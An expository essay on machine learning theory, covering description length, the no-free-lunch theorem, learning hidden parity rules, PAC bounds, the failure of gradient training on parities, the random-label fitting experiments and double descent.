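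The number of parameters can also overstate a formula's flexibility. The formula "fare = (a + b + c) × distance" has three parameters, but it can only produce straight lines through zero. MLweb's *Function classes with infinite VC-dimension* points out that the nearest-neighbor lookup table also has an infinite VC dimension, although it has no parameters to adjust, only a copy of the data.

An infinite VC dimension requires numbers of unlimited length. A formula with a single 32-bit parameter can't shatter more than 32 points, for the same reason that a network needs at least n bits to memorize any n labels.

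### Paying for every digit

A fairer measure of a model is its *description length*, the number of bits needed to write it down. The one-parameter formula isn't small by this measure, because α is a copy of the data in another notation. To reproduce n values at k bits each, α needs about nk bits, as many as the values themselves, and Boué's encoding uses a few more.

Jorma Rissanen turned this idea into a method in 1978. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019) summarizes the minimum description length principle as the claim that the shortest description of the data provides the best explanation of them. *Algorithmic information theory* (2008) splits the description into two parts, the theory and the data described with the theory's help. A complicated theory lengthens the first part, and a poor fit lengthens the second.

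Suppose the visitor with the taxi receipts has 1,000 of them, each showing a four-digit fare, down to the cent. Someone who already knows the distances needs 4,000 digits to write out the fares. If every fare follows the tariff exactly, "3 + 2x" replaces all of them. If the drivers round each fare by up to 4 cents, the formula no longer fits perfectly. But recording each error takes only one digit, so the total is about 1,000 digits plus the formula. With just the first three receipts, though, the list "5, 7, 9" is no longer than the formula, so those receipts alone give little reason to believe in the tariff.

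This suggests that a model has found a regularity only if its description is shorter than the data it reproduces. A model is unlikely to pass this test by luck, because there are far fewer short descriptions than datasets. In any language fixed beforehand, fewer than one in a thousand datasets of a given length can be shortened by more than ten bits. The hand-built network for a million pictures of handwritten digits fails by a wide margin, since its two million parameters at 32 bits each take up about 64 million bits, while the million labels would fit into 3.3 million. Freeborn also uses compression in a definition of understanding.

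The economist Alex Tabarrok drew a different conclusion from Piantadosi's result, writing on Marginal Revolution that it shows Occam's razor, the preference for simpler theories, to be wrong, since one parameter is enough to overfit. That follows only if simplicity means having few parameters. Measured in bits, the formula is about as complicated as the data, so Occam's razor gives no reason to prefer it. Mother Jones' *how to draw an elephant using trigonometry* (2018) raises the concern that a program searching for equations could easily choose one like this. That might happen if the program ignored the length of its numbers, but ordinary software would struggle to store the parameter, because a standard 64-bit number has 53 significant bits, enough for about six values at 8 bits each.

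Description length also has a problem, because no program can compute the length of the shortest description of every dataset. If one could, someone could write a second program that goes through all possible datasets in order and prints the first whose shortest description exceeds a million bits. The two programs together would describe that dataset in less than a million bits (if they were too long, a large enough threshold in place of a million would fix that), which is a contradiction. So anyone can prove that a dataset has a short description by producing one, but failing to find one proves little. For example, the first million digits of π look random, but a short program prints them.

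The answer also depends on the language. The answers from two general-purpose programming languages differ by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates one language into the other. This constant hardly matters for a million receipts, but it can decide the result for three. To avoid the same problem when drawing elephants, Jin and Yuan insist on widely recognized functions, since someone could otherwise define an "elephant curve" and draw it with zero parameters.

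Finally, a short description can be false. *A Simplicity Bubble Problem in Formal-Theoretic Learning Systems* (Abrahão, Zenil and colleagues, 2021) proves that for every learning algorithm, there are datasets large enough to lead it to a model that is too simple. The algorithm rates this model as the best possible, but new data diverge from it. The paper also shows that such a dataset is at least as probable as any other single dataset of its size or larger, up to a constant that depends on the algorithm. All the other datasets together may still be far more probable. The sizes involved depend on the Busy Beaver function, which grows faster than any function a computer can calculate.

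Much smaller datasets can mislead too. If all 1,000 of the visitor's rides were under 20 kilometers, "3 + 2x" compresses her receipts extremely well. But if the city caps fares at €50, the formula wrongly predicts €63 for a 30-kilometer ride.

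## Learning a hidden parity rule from examples

The visitor's formula failed on long rides because she had no receipts for long rides. How much a learner can infer beyond her data is easier to work out when she can count all the possible inputs.

Suppose a panel has n switches, only some of which are wired to a lamp, and the lamp is on when an odd number of the wired switches are up. Flipping a wired switch always turns the lamp on or off, so a tenant who could flip the switches one at a time would know the wiring after n flips. But she has only a log of the positions of all the switches at random moments and whether the lamp was on.

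Computer scientists call this *learning parity*. The input is a row of n bits, where 1 means a switch is up. The label indicates whether an unknown subset of the bits contains an odd number of ones. XOR, which the perceptron cannot learn, is the parity of two bits.

A model that fits certainly exists. A table with 2^n rows can hold any rule for how n switches control the lamp, and a network can be far smaller. According to *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017), one hidden layer of about 3n/2 ReLU units can represent any parity of n bits. For 30 switches, that is 45 units, compared with over a billion rows in the table.

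### Six rows out of eight

Suppose there are three switches, and the log covers six of the eight possible positions.

| Switch 1 | Switch 2 | Switch 3 | Lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| down | down | down | off |
| down | down | up | on |
| down | up | down | off |
| down | up | up | on |
| up | down | down | on |
| up | down | up | off |
| up | up | down | ? |
| up | up | up | ? |

There are four ways to fill in the last two rows, and all four fit the log perfectly. Whatever the tenant guesses, she gets both rows right under one of them, one row right under two, and neither right under the last. On average she is right half the time, no better than flipping a coin. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) work through the same case in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, with a learner that predicts whether a bowl of oatmeal will be tasty from its temperature, color and smell.

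The same count works for any number of switches and any incomplete log. Averaged over all possible target functions, each with the same weight, every learning algorithm gets half of the unseen yes-or-no labels wrong. This result is called the *no-free-lunch theorem*. Researchers often choose between algorithms by *cross-validation*, which means setting aside part of the data and keeping the algorithm that predicts that part best. Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, used the theorem to show that keeping the algorithm that predicts that part *worst* beats cross-validation on new inputs for "as many" targets as cross-validation beats it.

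The theorem depends on giving all targets equal weight. With three switches there are 256 possible tables, and treating them as equally likely is the same as assuming that a coin flip decided whether the lamp was on in each row. Seeing six rows would then give no information about the other two. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that the theorem therefore only compares learning algorithms in a world where nothing can be learned, and that Wolpert must justify assuming such a world.

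In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) add evidence that real-world data differ from random data. Nearly all tables drawn by coin flips are incompressible, but trained networks could compress the labels of most of the real datasets the researchers tried. They also found that networks tend toward simple patterns. Networks designed for images did well on records of airline delays and advertising clicks, which have no spatial structure, and even language models with random, untrained parameters were biased toward simple sequences.

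Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, replies that he never advocated equal weights. He argues that showing the weights are unequal doesn't yet justify any particular algorithm, because an algorithm does well only if its preferences match the problems it meets. Goldblum and colleagues answer this by naming the preference and measuring it in both the algorithms and the problems. Their answer is a finding about the world, so it doesn't contradict the theorem, which only rules out justifying an algorithm without such a finding.

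Sterkenburg and Grünwald also defend a weaker statement that needs no weights. For any algorithm that takes only data as input, there is a target on which it does badly and another algorithm does well. In one textbook version, if an algorithm sees at most half of the possible inputs, there is a target for which its expected error over all inputs is at least a quarter, even though another algorithm would get that target exactly right. This is enough to show that "some method solves any problem" doesn't follow from "some model fits any dataset".

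### Assuming a parity

The tenant knows how hall lamps work, so she assumes the rule is a parity. That leaves only eight candidates, one for each subset of the three switches, and the three rows with a single switch up are enough to identify the right one. Switches 1 and 3 turn the lamp on and switch 2 doesn't, so the lamp is on in the seventh row and off in the eighth. The other three ways to fill in those two rows also fit the log, but they aren't parities.

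She doesn't need such convenient rows. Let s₁ be 1 if switch 1 has a wire to the lamp and 0 if it doesn't, and likewise for s₂ and s₃. Every log entry is then an equation in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. Suppose the lamp is on with switches 1 and 2 up, on with 2 and 3 up, and off with all three up:

- s₁ + s₂ = 1
- s₂ + s₃ = 1
- s₁ + s₂ + s₃ = 0

Adding the first equation to the third cancels s₁ and s₂ and leaves s₃ = 1. The second equation then gives s₂ = 0, and the first gives s₁ = 1. This method of solving equations by adding them together is called Gaussian elimination. It takes roughly n³ steps, so a computer can solve for a thousand switches in about a second.

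Every entry that doesn't follow from earlier ones halves the number of possible wirings, so n independent entries reduce 2^n wirings to one. Random entries sometimes repeat information, but n + 10 of them are enough to identify the wiring with probability above 99.9%.

Leslie Valiant's 1984 theory of *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning gives a general definition of this kind of success. A rule's error is the probability that it gets a new input wrong, when new inputs come from the same distribution as the examples. A class of candidate rules is PAC learnable if there is an algorithm that, for every ε and δ between 0 and 1, can use m(ε, δ) independent examples to return, with probability at least 1 − δ, a rule whose error is at most ε. The same number of examples, m(ε, δ), must be enough for every distribution of inputs and for every candidate that could be the true rule. The *agnostic*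 version allows for noisy labels and for true rules outside the class, and requires the error to be within ε of the best candidate's error.

For a finite class H, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, give the bound

m(ε, δ) ≤ ln(|H|/δ) / ε, rounded up,

where |H| is the number of candidates. The reason is short. A rule with an error above ε matches one random example with probability below 1 − ε, and m examples with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). The probability that *any* bad candidate matches all m examples is therefore below |H|e^(−εm), and with the number of examples in the formula this is at most δ.

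With 256 switches there are 2^256 parities. The formula requires 18,436 log entries to get the error below 1% with 99.9% confidence, while the full table has about 10^77 rows. The tenant needs only 266 entries because hers are uniformly random, whereas the formula covers every distribution. If she allows all possible tables as candidates, the formula requires about 69 times as many entries as the table has rows.

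The bound applies to any algorithm that returns a perfect fit from the class. So a perfect fit is good evidence that a rule will predict well on new inputs if the learner fixed a small enough set of candidate rules before seeing the data. For infinite classes, the VC dimension replaces the logarithm of |H| in the bound.

Valiant's definition also required the algorithm to run in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David leave this requirement out at first, to separate the question of data from that of computing. The two questions have had the same answer so far for the tenant's problem.

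### One wrong entry in ten

Now suppose one lamp reading in ten in the log is wrong. The tenant needs more data, but not much more. With 256 switches and 1,500 entries, the true wiring will match about 90% of the log, and it's nearly certain that every other wiring will match less than 75%. She could identify the right one by checking every possible wiring, but there are 2^256 of them, which is far too many to check.

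Gaussian elimination no longer helps, because adding entries also adds their errors. The sum of t entries has the right label with probability ½ + ½ × 0.8^t. To isolate one switch out of 256, elimination typically adds about 128 entries, and the result is right about 50.00000000002% of the time.

A better method isolates a switch with far fewer additions. Blum, Kalai and Wasserman published one in 2003 in *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model*. For 256 switches, it divides the panel into four blocks of 64. It sorts the entries by the positions in the last block and adds together entries that agree there, which cancels the whole block at once. For example, 1010 and 0110 agree in the last two places, so their sum, 1100, has zeros there. The method then repeats this for the next block. After a few rounds, it has sums of at most 16 entries that isolate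 a single switch. These sums are right about 51.4% of the time, so a majority vote over tens of thousands of them gives a reliable answer.

This method requires an enormous log. The tenant needs more than 2^64 entries for enough of them to agree on a block of 64 switches. In general, the method takes 2^(O(n/log n)) examples and about as much time, where the O hides a constant factor. This is less than 2^n but far from polynomial. Lyubashevsky later cut the number of examples to slightly more than n by adding random groups of entries together to make new ones, but this raised the time to 2^(O(n/log log n)). *Strongly Refuting Semirandom Linear Systems in Subexponential Time* (Kothari, Lin and Manohar, 2026) reports that nobody has improved on these two results in over twenty years.

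Many researchers believe that no fast method exists. *Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations* (2026) states the usual assumption precisely: no randomized polynomial-time algorithm recovers a randomly chosen subset with constant probability once n is large. Cryptographers rely on this assumption for encryption and message authentication, but it remains a conjecture. Researchers often take the failure of the sum-of-squares hierarchy, a broad family of algorithms, as a sign that a problem is hard. That inference doesn't work here, because Kothari and colleagues found an algorithm that beats the whole family at the opposite task, certifying that no parity rule matches much more than half of a set of randomly labeled examples.

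Knowing that only a few switches matter does help. If 3 of the 256 are wired to the lamp, there are under three million subsets to check, but with 20 there are about 3 × 10^29. According to *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025), the best known algorithm for finding k wired switches among n takes time n^(ck) for some c below 1. Researchers conjecture that the exponent has to grow in proportion to k.

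### Training a network on clean labels

Training a neural network to learn a parity rule usually fails even without noise, when Gaussian elimination would solve the problem instantly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues picked random subsets of d bits and trained a network with one hidden layer of 10d ReLU units, more than enough to represent every parity. Accuracy fell as d grew, and at around 30 bits the network did no better than guessing after any reasonable amount of training, while elimination needs about 40 examples for the same task.

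The cause is the *gradient*, the direction in which training changes the parameters at each step. Training only works if this direction depends on the rule to be learned, and for parities it hardly does. Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs. For example, the parity of switch 1 alone and the parity of switches 1 and 3 differ exactly when switch 3 is up. Because of this, no single function can correlate strongly with many parities. If a function outputs +1 or −1, its squared correlations with all 2^d parities add up to 1, so the average is 1/2^d. The same limit applies to the function the network computes and to the one it would compute after a small change in its parameters.

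Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved this as a theorem. If G measures how strongly the network's output responds to its parameters, and d is the number of switches, the part of the gradient that depends on the hidden subset has an average squared size of at most G²/2^d. With 100 switches, this part is typically smaller than G/10^15, and the rounding errors of ordinary software are large enough to hide it. Making the network deeper or wider doesn't change the factor of 2^d.

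The theorem concerns a randomly chosen subset, so some particular parity might still be easy to learn. In *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, Shoshani and Shamir (2025) proved that, for one-hidden-layer ReLU networks, gradient descent with small random perturbations fails on *every* fixed parity above some minimal size, including the parity of all the bits. However, a network that reads the bits one at a time and keeps a memory can learn the parity of all of them.

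This is a counterexample to the strongest version of the argument from perfect fit. The inputs determine the label, the data can be unlimited, and the network is large enough, yet the usual training still doesn't find the rule. A parity on 30 switches takes only 30 bits to write down, so a learner that preferred short descriptions would pick it out. The simplicity that networks favor must therefore be of a narrower kind. A defender can fairly answer that hidden parities are artificial and that few practical problems look like them.

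Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, proved a result that seems to contradict all this. If any polynomial-time algorithm can learn a class of functions from examples, then a network of polynomial size can learn it too, by *stochastic gradient descent*, which here means updating the parameters after each example. This includes parities. But someone has to design the starting parameters carefully instead of drawing them at random. In effect, the designer builds a learning program such as Gaussian elimination into the network, and the training steps run it. The starting parameters don't depend on which switches are wired to the lamp.

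Abbe and Sandon also proved that the result fails for gradients averaged over many examples with a little noise added, whatever the starting parameters. A gradient from one example depends heavily on that example's label, and averaging cancels most of this information. They concede that there may be no practical reason to run a learning program in such a roundabout way. But their theorem does show that gradient descent has no general limit that holds for every starting point and every way of feeding in the data. They conjecture that training from the random starting parameters engineers normally use fails on any target that has almost no correlation with a random network.

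### Labels for the steps in between

Another way around the obstacle is to train the network on intermediate answers as well as the final one. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues tested this with sets of k pictures, each showing a line that slopes up or down, where the label was the parity of the slopes. They trained one system for 20,000 steps on the final label alone, and another for 2,500 steps on both the final label and the slope in each picture. The second system did better, and its lead grew quickly with k until the first system made no progress.

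Recent work does the same with transformers, the type of network behind current language models, which can write out intermediate results (a *chain of thought*) before answering. If switches 1, 3, 7 and 8 are wired to the lamp, the written steps could be the parity of 1 and 3, the parity of 7 and 8, and the parity of those two results. Each step combines only two values, and 30 switches form 435 pairs, compared with a billion subsets, so the gradient for a single step contains a usable signal.

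Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, proved that a one-layer transformer can learn a parity in a single update if it receives the correct intermediate results during training. For the parity of all the bits, *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) derives a much better learning guarantee with intermediate steps than without them. The steps also help when the labels are noisy. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) studies cases where learning from final answers alone is believed to be infeasible but learning from written steps is tractable, even though errors in the steps accumulate.

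Two papers from 2026 go further by training transformers to stop writing out the steps. In *Learning through Internalization* (2026), a simplified one-layer transformer first learns to write the whole chain. Training then gradually deletes the written steps until the network outputs the parity directly. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for deeper transformers. For a parity of k bits, its training schedule needs log₂ k stages, so a parity of 16 bits takes four, and the number of examples grows only polynomially with n. In the paper's experiments, the deeper layers gradually learned to do the computation previously done in the written steps.

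Gradient training can find the right parameters when the examples include intermediate steps, but someone who already knew the wiring had to write those steps. The tenant's log doesn't include them, and if it did, she could read off the wired switches almost directly. These results therefore solve a different learning problem with better data. They are still useful wherever people can supply worked solutions, as they can for school arithmetic.

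### Enough data for every distribution

The best case for "solvable in principle" is a 1977 proof by the statistician Charles Stone, which doesn't involve neural networks. Stone showed that some learning methods approach the lowest possible error for *every* distribution of inputs and labels as the amount of data grows. The lowest possible error is what remains for a predictor who knows all the probabilities. In the unreliable log it is 10%, since nobody can predict which readings will be wrong.

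One method with this property is a relative of the lookup table. To label a new input, it finds the k nearest stored examples and takes a majority vote. As the data grow, k must grow without limit while becoming a smaller and smaller share of the whole. Nothing else is required. The target needn't be simple or continuous, and nobody has to guess what kind of rule it is. (The method doesn't fit noisy data perfectly, because the neighbors can outvote a wrong label.)

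Stone's theorem doesn't contradict the no-free-lunch theorem, because the two put their conditions in a different order. Stone's theorem fixes the distribution first and then lets the data grow as much as necessary, while the no-free-lunch theorem shows that once the amount of data is fixed, there is a target on which the method fails.

Luc Devroye proved in 1982 that this order matters. For any learning method and any sequence of positive numbers that shrinks to zero, however slowly, there is a distribution for which the method's error exceeds the lowest possible error by more than the corresponding term of the sequence at infinitely many sample sizes. So no fixed number of examples, whether a million or any other, can guarantee an error within 1% of the best for every distribution.

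If the tenant's log doesn't contain the exact switch positions she's asking about, the nearest entries differ in a switch or two, and she doesn't know whether those switches matter. Voting among neighbors will only work reliably once the log contains nearly every combination of positions many times over, which for 256 switches means more than 10^77 entries. She is certain to succeed eventually, but by then she will have filled in the whole table.

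### A learning problem that the axioms of mathematics leave open

For some learning problems, it is impossible to prove either way whether a method exists. *Learnability can be undecidable* (Ben-David, Hrubeš and colleagues, 2019) describes a website that has to choose an advertisement. Each ad targets a set of people, and the site wants the ad whose targets visit most often, but it has to choose using only a sample of past visitors.

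In the troublesome version, each visitor is a point between 0 and 1, and every finite set of points has an ad that targets it. The visitors come from a finite set of unknown size. Targeting only the visitors in the sample isn't enough, because the learner might have a sample of 99 when there are a million equally frequent visitors. She has to include points she has never seen.

If visitors had whole numbers instead, this would be easy. She could pick the ad that targets every number up to the largest in her sample. With 99 past visitors, the chance that the next one has a larger number than all of them is at most 1 in 100. But nobody can list the points between 0 and 1 in the way one lists whole numbers, and whether some substitute for the list exists depends on how many points there are. The *continuum hypothesis* holds that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers and smaller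 than the set of real numbers. Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen showed that the standard axioms of mathematics can neither refute nor prove it. According to Reyzin, in *Unprovability comes to machine learning*, the ad problem is learnable if and only if the hypothesis is true. (Strictly speaking, a somewhat weaker condition on the number of points is enough, but the axioms don't settle that one either.)

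This has little bearing on ordinary machine learning. Reyzin notes that the difficulty can't arise in PAC learning because the VC dimension is too simple a quantity, and that the practical use of the new model is unknown. A contributor to a logic mailing list objected in *Learnability* (2019) that the learner in the proof has to output an infinite amount of information, since a single point between 0 and 1 can have infinitely many digits. The problem disappears on a real computer because, if every visitor is a 64-bit number, there are finitely many possible visitors and one ad can target them all.

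Sehra, Flores and Montañez, in *Undecidability of Underfitting in Learning Algorithms*, use "undecidable" in another sense, closer to everyday computing. They prove that no program can tell, for every learning algorithm and dataset, whether the algorithm will ever fit the data. Their proof uses a dataset with one example and an algorithm that starts with a constant answer, runs some other program, and memorizes the example only if that program finishes. Predicting whether the algorithm will fit the example then requires predicting whether an arbitrary program will finish, which Alan Turing proved impossible in general. So the first of the five questions is easy if it means whether some model can fit a dataset, but it has no general answer if it means whether a given algorithm will.

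### If P equaled NP

The obstacle in noisy parity is computing time. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class for which it can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Whether the two classes are equal is an open question. A computer can check a proposed wiring against the log in a single pass, so if P = NP, a polynomial-time algorithm for noisy parity exists and the conjecture that cryptographers rely on is false. Most researchers expect that P and NP are different, but assuming they are equal helps show what would remain of the five questions if computing time were no obstacle.

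In a blog post from around 2017, which he quotes in *Complexity and Explainable AI* (2023), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow argued that if P = NP and the algorithm were quick, anyone could find the smallest possible circuit for a task such as planning the shortest route through a list of cities. But they "would have no clue why that circuit works". For a parity, the smallest circuit would be easy to read, since it would just combine the wired switches. Fortnow's point is that other tasks may have no readable solution, and a perfect search would find an unreadable one just as easily.

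Ryan Williams, another complexity theorist, replied that the same power would also find the shortest proof that the circuit does what it should, and would prove any other true claim about it, as long as the proofs weren't too long. A person might not be able to follow the proof, but software could check it. Fortnow accepted much of this. He wrote that perhaps nobody would understand how the circuit worked, but they could get an answer to any question about it.

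Williams's reply does need a precise claim to prove, such as "This circuit finds the shortest route for any list of up to 50 cities." Most of the tasks that people give to neural networks only allow vaguer claims, such as "This network translates Hungarian well." In 2023 Fortnow suggested that strong language models could make up for the lack of a precise claim by explaining their own decisions. Google Translate had used male pronouns in its English version of an obituary of the mathematician Vera Sós, because Hungarian pronouns have no gender. ChatGPT corrected them and, when Fortnow asked why, answered that Vera is a woman's name. A reader asked how Fortnow could tell that this was the actual reason and not just more plausible text. Fortnow admitted that his suggestion was somewhat circular, and that the best one could hope for was an oversimplified view of the model's reasoning.

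## Image classifiers that fit random labels, and perfect fits that still predict well

Ordinary training can't find a hidden parity rule on 30 switches, but it regularly produces networks that recognize animals in photographs they weren't trained on. These networks are large enough to memorize their training photographs, so it isn't obvious why they also recognize animals in new ones. Zhang and colleagues, who also proved that 2n + d parameters are enough to reproduce any table, investigated this in 2016. They removed the relation between the photographs and their labels and trained the same networks again.

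### The random-label experiments

Most of their experiments used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training pictures and 10,000 test pictures in ten classes. Two of the networks, smaller versions of the well-known designs Inception and AlexNet, were *convolutional*, meaning they slide small pattern detectors across the picture. The other two were *fully connected*, so every unit in the first layer received every pixel.

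Zhang and colleagues then replaced every training label with a class picked at random from the ten. They left the pictures, the networks and the training settings unchanged.

| Network | Parameters | Training accuracy, true labels | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1.6 million | 100% | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
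| Small AlexNet | 1.4 million | 100% | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, 3 hidden layers | 1.7 million | 100% | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| Fully connected, 1 hidden layer | 1.2 million | 100% | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

Guessing is correct 10% of the time. The random labels took longer to fit than the true ones, but only by a small constant factor. On ImageNet, which has 1.28 million pictures in a thousand classes, a full-sized Inception network fitted 95.2% of the random labels without any tuning for the task. With the true labels and the same settings, it classified 59.8% of new pictures correctly, compared with 0.1% for guessing.

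The networks could also fit CIFAR-10 with scrambled pictures. In one version, Zhang and colleagues rearranged the pixels of every picture in the same way. This loses no information, and on average it makes no difference to a fully connected network, because its structure doesn't depend on which pixels are neighbors. In another version, they rearranged each picture's pixels differently, which left little more than its mix of colors. The networks started to fit these pictures sooner than intact photographs with random labels. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because scrambled pictures differ more from one another than two photographs of cats do.

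The small Inception network fits both sets of labels perfectly, but its test error is about 14% with the true labels and 90% with the random ones. The two runs have the same number of parameters, training error and capacity to fit, so none of these can explain the difference or give a reason to expect good predictions.

Guarantees based on the VC dimension don't help either, because they require a much smaller family of rules than one that can match random labels on 50,000 pictures. Statisticians also use *Rademacher complexity*, which measures how well the best rule in a family can match labels chosen by coin flips, and it is close to its maximum for these networks.

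Another possible explanation was *regularization*, which covers techniques that discourage complicated fits. Weight decay, which penalizes large weights, raised the small Inception network's test accuracy from 85.75% to only 86.03%. Adding random cropping of the training pictures raised it to 89.05%. The choice of architecture mattered much more, since the fully connected networks never got beyond about 53%. Some of the inductive bias must therefore come from the architecture, even though all four architectures can memorize.

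Zhang and colleagues also tried replacing only some of the labels with random ones. The networks fitted every mixture perfectly, including the wrong labels, but still learned from the correct ones. Their test error rose gradually toward 90% as the share of random labels increased.

### How training on noise differs from training on photographs

*A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2017) presents evidence against an explanation these results might suggest, that networks always memorize and that memorized photographs just happen to be useful for recognizing new ones.

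In one experiment, researchers trained a network from 100 random starting points, each time for a single pass through the data, and counted how often it got each of 1,000 examples wrong. If a network stores its examples one by one, they should all be about equally hard. When the inputs were pure noise, the examples differed in difficulty no more than chance would produce. With real pictures, the network got some examples right almost every time and others wrong almost every time. The easy ones presumably fit a pattern that many examples share.

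In another test, on 1,000 small pictures of digits, they calculated how much a slight change to each training example would have affected the network's later errors. Only some of the real pictures had much influence, but nearly all of the noise examples did. They also found that tiny alterations flipped the predicted class of many more pictures in networks trained on noise, which suggests that such networks draw more convoluted boundaries between classes.

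Arpit and colleagues conclude that networks learn simple patterns first and then memorize the rest. Dropout, a regularization method that switches off random units during training, could limit memorization without hurting performance on real data.

Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, examined how networks that memorize their training data classify new pictures. They trained 20 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with the true labels, and 20 more with a single set of random labels. The networks in each group started from different random parameters. Those trained on true labels made similar predictions on the test pictures. Those trained on random labels agreed almost perfectly on the training pictures, but their predictions on the test pictures became more confident and disagreed more as training continued. Across different starting parameters, all ten labels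 were equally likely for any given test picture.

This rules out a natural guess about memorizing networks, which is that they all label a new picture like the most similar stored one. If they shared a measure of similarity, they would agree. It also bears on the question of whether the data pick out the target function. With true labels, the data and the training procedure together nearly settle what the network will predict, while with random labels the starting point decides. (Agreement doesn't guarantee correctness, since 20 networks can share a mistake.)

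Attri and Guth suggest that networks use no inductive bias when they memorize arbitrary labels. That goes further than the evidence, because a bias could exclude most functions and still leave many, with the starting point determining which one the network learns.

Attri and Guth also found that networks don't memorize examples independently. According to the curve they fitted, a network has to see each picture nearly 60 times to learn 95% of the random labels in a set of 3,125, but only about 36 times in a set of 50,000. Arpit and colleagues, who used a different type of network, had found that larger sets of noise inputs needed more passes, not fewer. Attri and Guth's result for noise inputs depended on how many examples the network processed at once. Neither paper explains the effect.

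### One bill for apples and pears

A model that fits its training data perfectly can predict well or badly, depending on which perfect fit the learner picks. Statisticians used to come close to teaching that such a model must predict badly, and one standard textbook warns that a model with zero training error "will typically generalize poorly". The smallest example of a choice between perfect fits has one data point and two weights.

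A shopper pays €5 for 2 kilograms of apples and 1 kilogram of pears. The input is (2, 1), the label is 5, and the weights are the two prices per kilogram. She wants to know what a kilogram of apples costs by itself, which is the input (1, 0). Many pairs of prices fit the bill exactly:

- Weights (2, 1) make apples €2 and pears €1, so the prediction is 2.
- Weights (0, 5) make apples free and pears €5, so the prediction is 0.
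- Weights (2.5, 0) make apples €2.50 and pears free, so the prediction is 2.5.

The *minimum-norm* rule picks the perfect fit whose squared weights have the smallest sum. The sums are 5, 25 and 6.25, so the rule picks (2, 1) over the other two, and no other perfect fit has a smaller sum.

Gradient descent reaches the same fit without any instruction to keep the weights small. It changes the weights in proportion to the error multiplied by the input. If both weights, here the prices, start at zero, the predicted bill is 0 and the error is 5. With a step size of 0.1, the weights move by 0.1 × 5 × (2, 1), to (1, 0.5). The error is now 2.5, and the next step takes them to (1.5, 0.75). Every step points in the direction (2, 1), so the weights converge to (2, 1). *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) notes that gradient descent from zero reaches the minimum-norm fit in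 any linear regression with more weights than examples. Other starting points can lead to a different fit. At (0, 5), for example, the error is already zero, so the weights don't change.

All perfect fits agree about baskets with twice as many apples as pears. Choosing the minimum-norm fit also means assuming that the target doesn't change in directions the data don't cover. Here, the bill would have to stay the same when the shopper swaps two kilograms of pears for one of apples. That's right if apples cost €2 a kilogram and pears cost €1. But if apples are free and pears cost €5, the assumption is wrong, because the swap saves her €10. So the minimum-norm fit is a good choice if the target hardly varies in the directions missing from the data, or if new inputs rarely differ from the old ones in those directions.

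The choice also depends on the units. If the shopper records the pears in units of 100 grams, the input becomes (2, 10), and the minimum-norm weights are about 0.10 and 0.48. Apples now cost about 10 cents a kilogram instead of €2, although the bill and the rule are the same. The answer also changes with the definition of "small". In the original units, for example, (2.5, 0) has the smallest sum of absolute values.

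Zhang and colleagues computed a minimum-norm perfect fit to MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. It got 1.2% of the test digits wrong, and its weights had a norm (the square root of the sum of their squares) of about 220. When they first converted the pictures into wave-like patterns, the test error fell to 0.6%, but the norm rose to 390. A small norm can help in choosing between fits that use the same features, but not in choosing which features to use.

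### More parameters than examples

In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018), Belkin, Hsu and colleagues measured what happens as a model grows past the size at which it can fit all its training data. They predicted the labels of 10,000 handwritten digits with weighted sums of random features of the images. When several perfect fits existed, they used the one whose weights had the smallest norm.

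As they added features, the test error first fell and then rose, as textbooks describe. With 10,000 features, just enough for a perfect fit, the predictions were worthless. When they added still more features, the error fell again, eventually below the lowest error of the small models. They called this pattern *double descent*.

The peak occurs because a model that can only just fit the data has only one perfect fit. Suppose the taxi passenger has receipts for rides of 2 and 2.1 kilometers. The tariff gives €7 and €7.20, but the second driver rounded his fare up to €7.50. A straight line has two parameters, so only one line passes through both receipts. It rises by €5 per kilometer and predicts €47 for a 10-kilometer ride, while the tariff gives €23. A model with more parameters than receipts has many perfect fits, so the learner can pick a less steep one.

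Adding features also makes smoother fits possible. For ten points on a line, the smallest-norm fit had a norm of about 695 with 40 features and about 159 with 4,000, and the curve with 4,000 features was visibly smoother.

Belkin and colleagues also found double descent in fully connected networks, where the peak came at about 40,000 parameters for 4,000 digits in ten classes. They found it in random forests too, which average many decision trees, so it isn't specific to neural networks. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) cites related papers going back to 1989. Belkin and colleagues estimate that the peak for a dataset as large as ImageNet would be at around a billion parameters. Many networks for ImageNet are smaller than that, so the textbook account may still apply to them.

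Having few parameters doesn't guarantee good predictions. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizability of Memorization Neural Networks*, studied yes-or-no problems in which the two classes don't touch. They proved that for almost every such problem, some network with about √n parameters, which is about as few as a memorizing network can have, fits n examples perfectly but fails to generalize.

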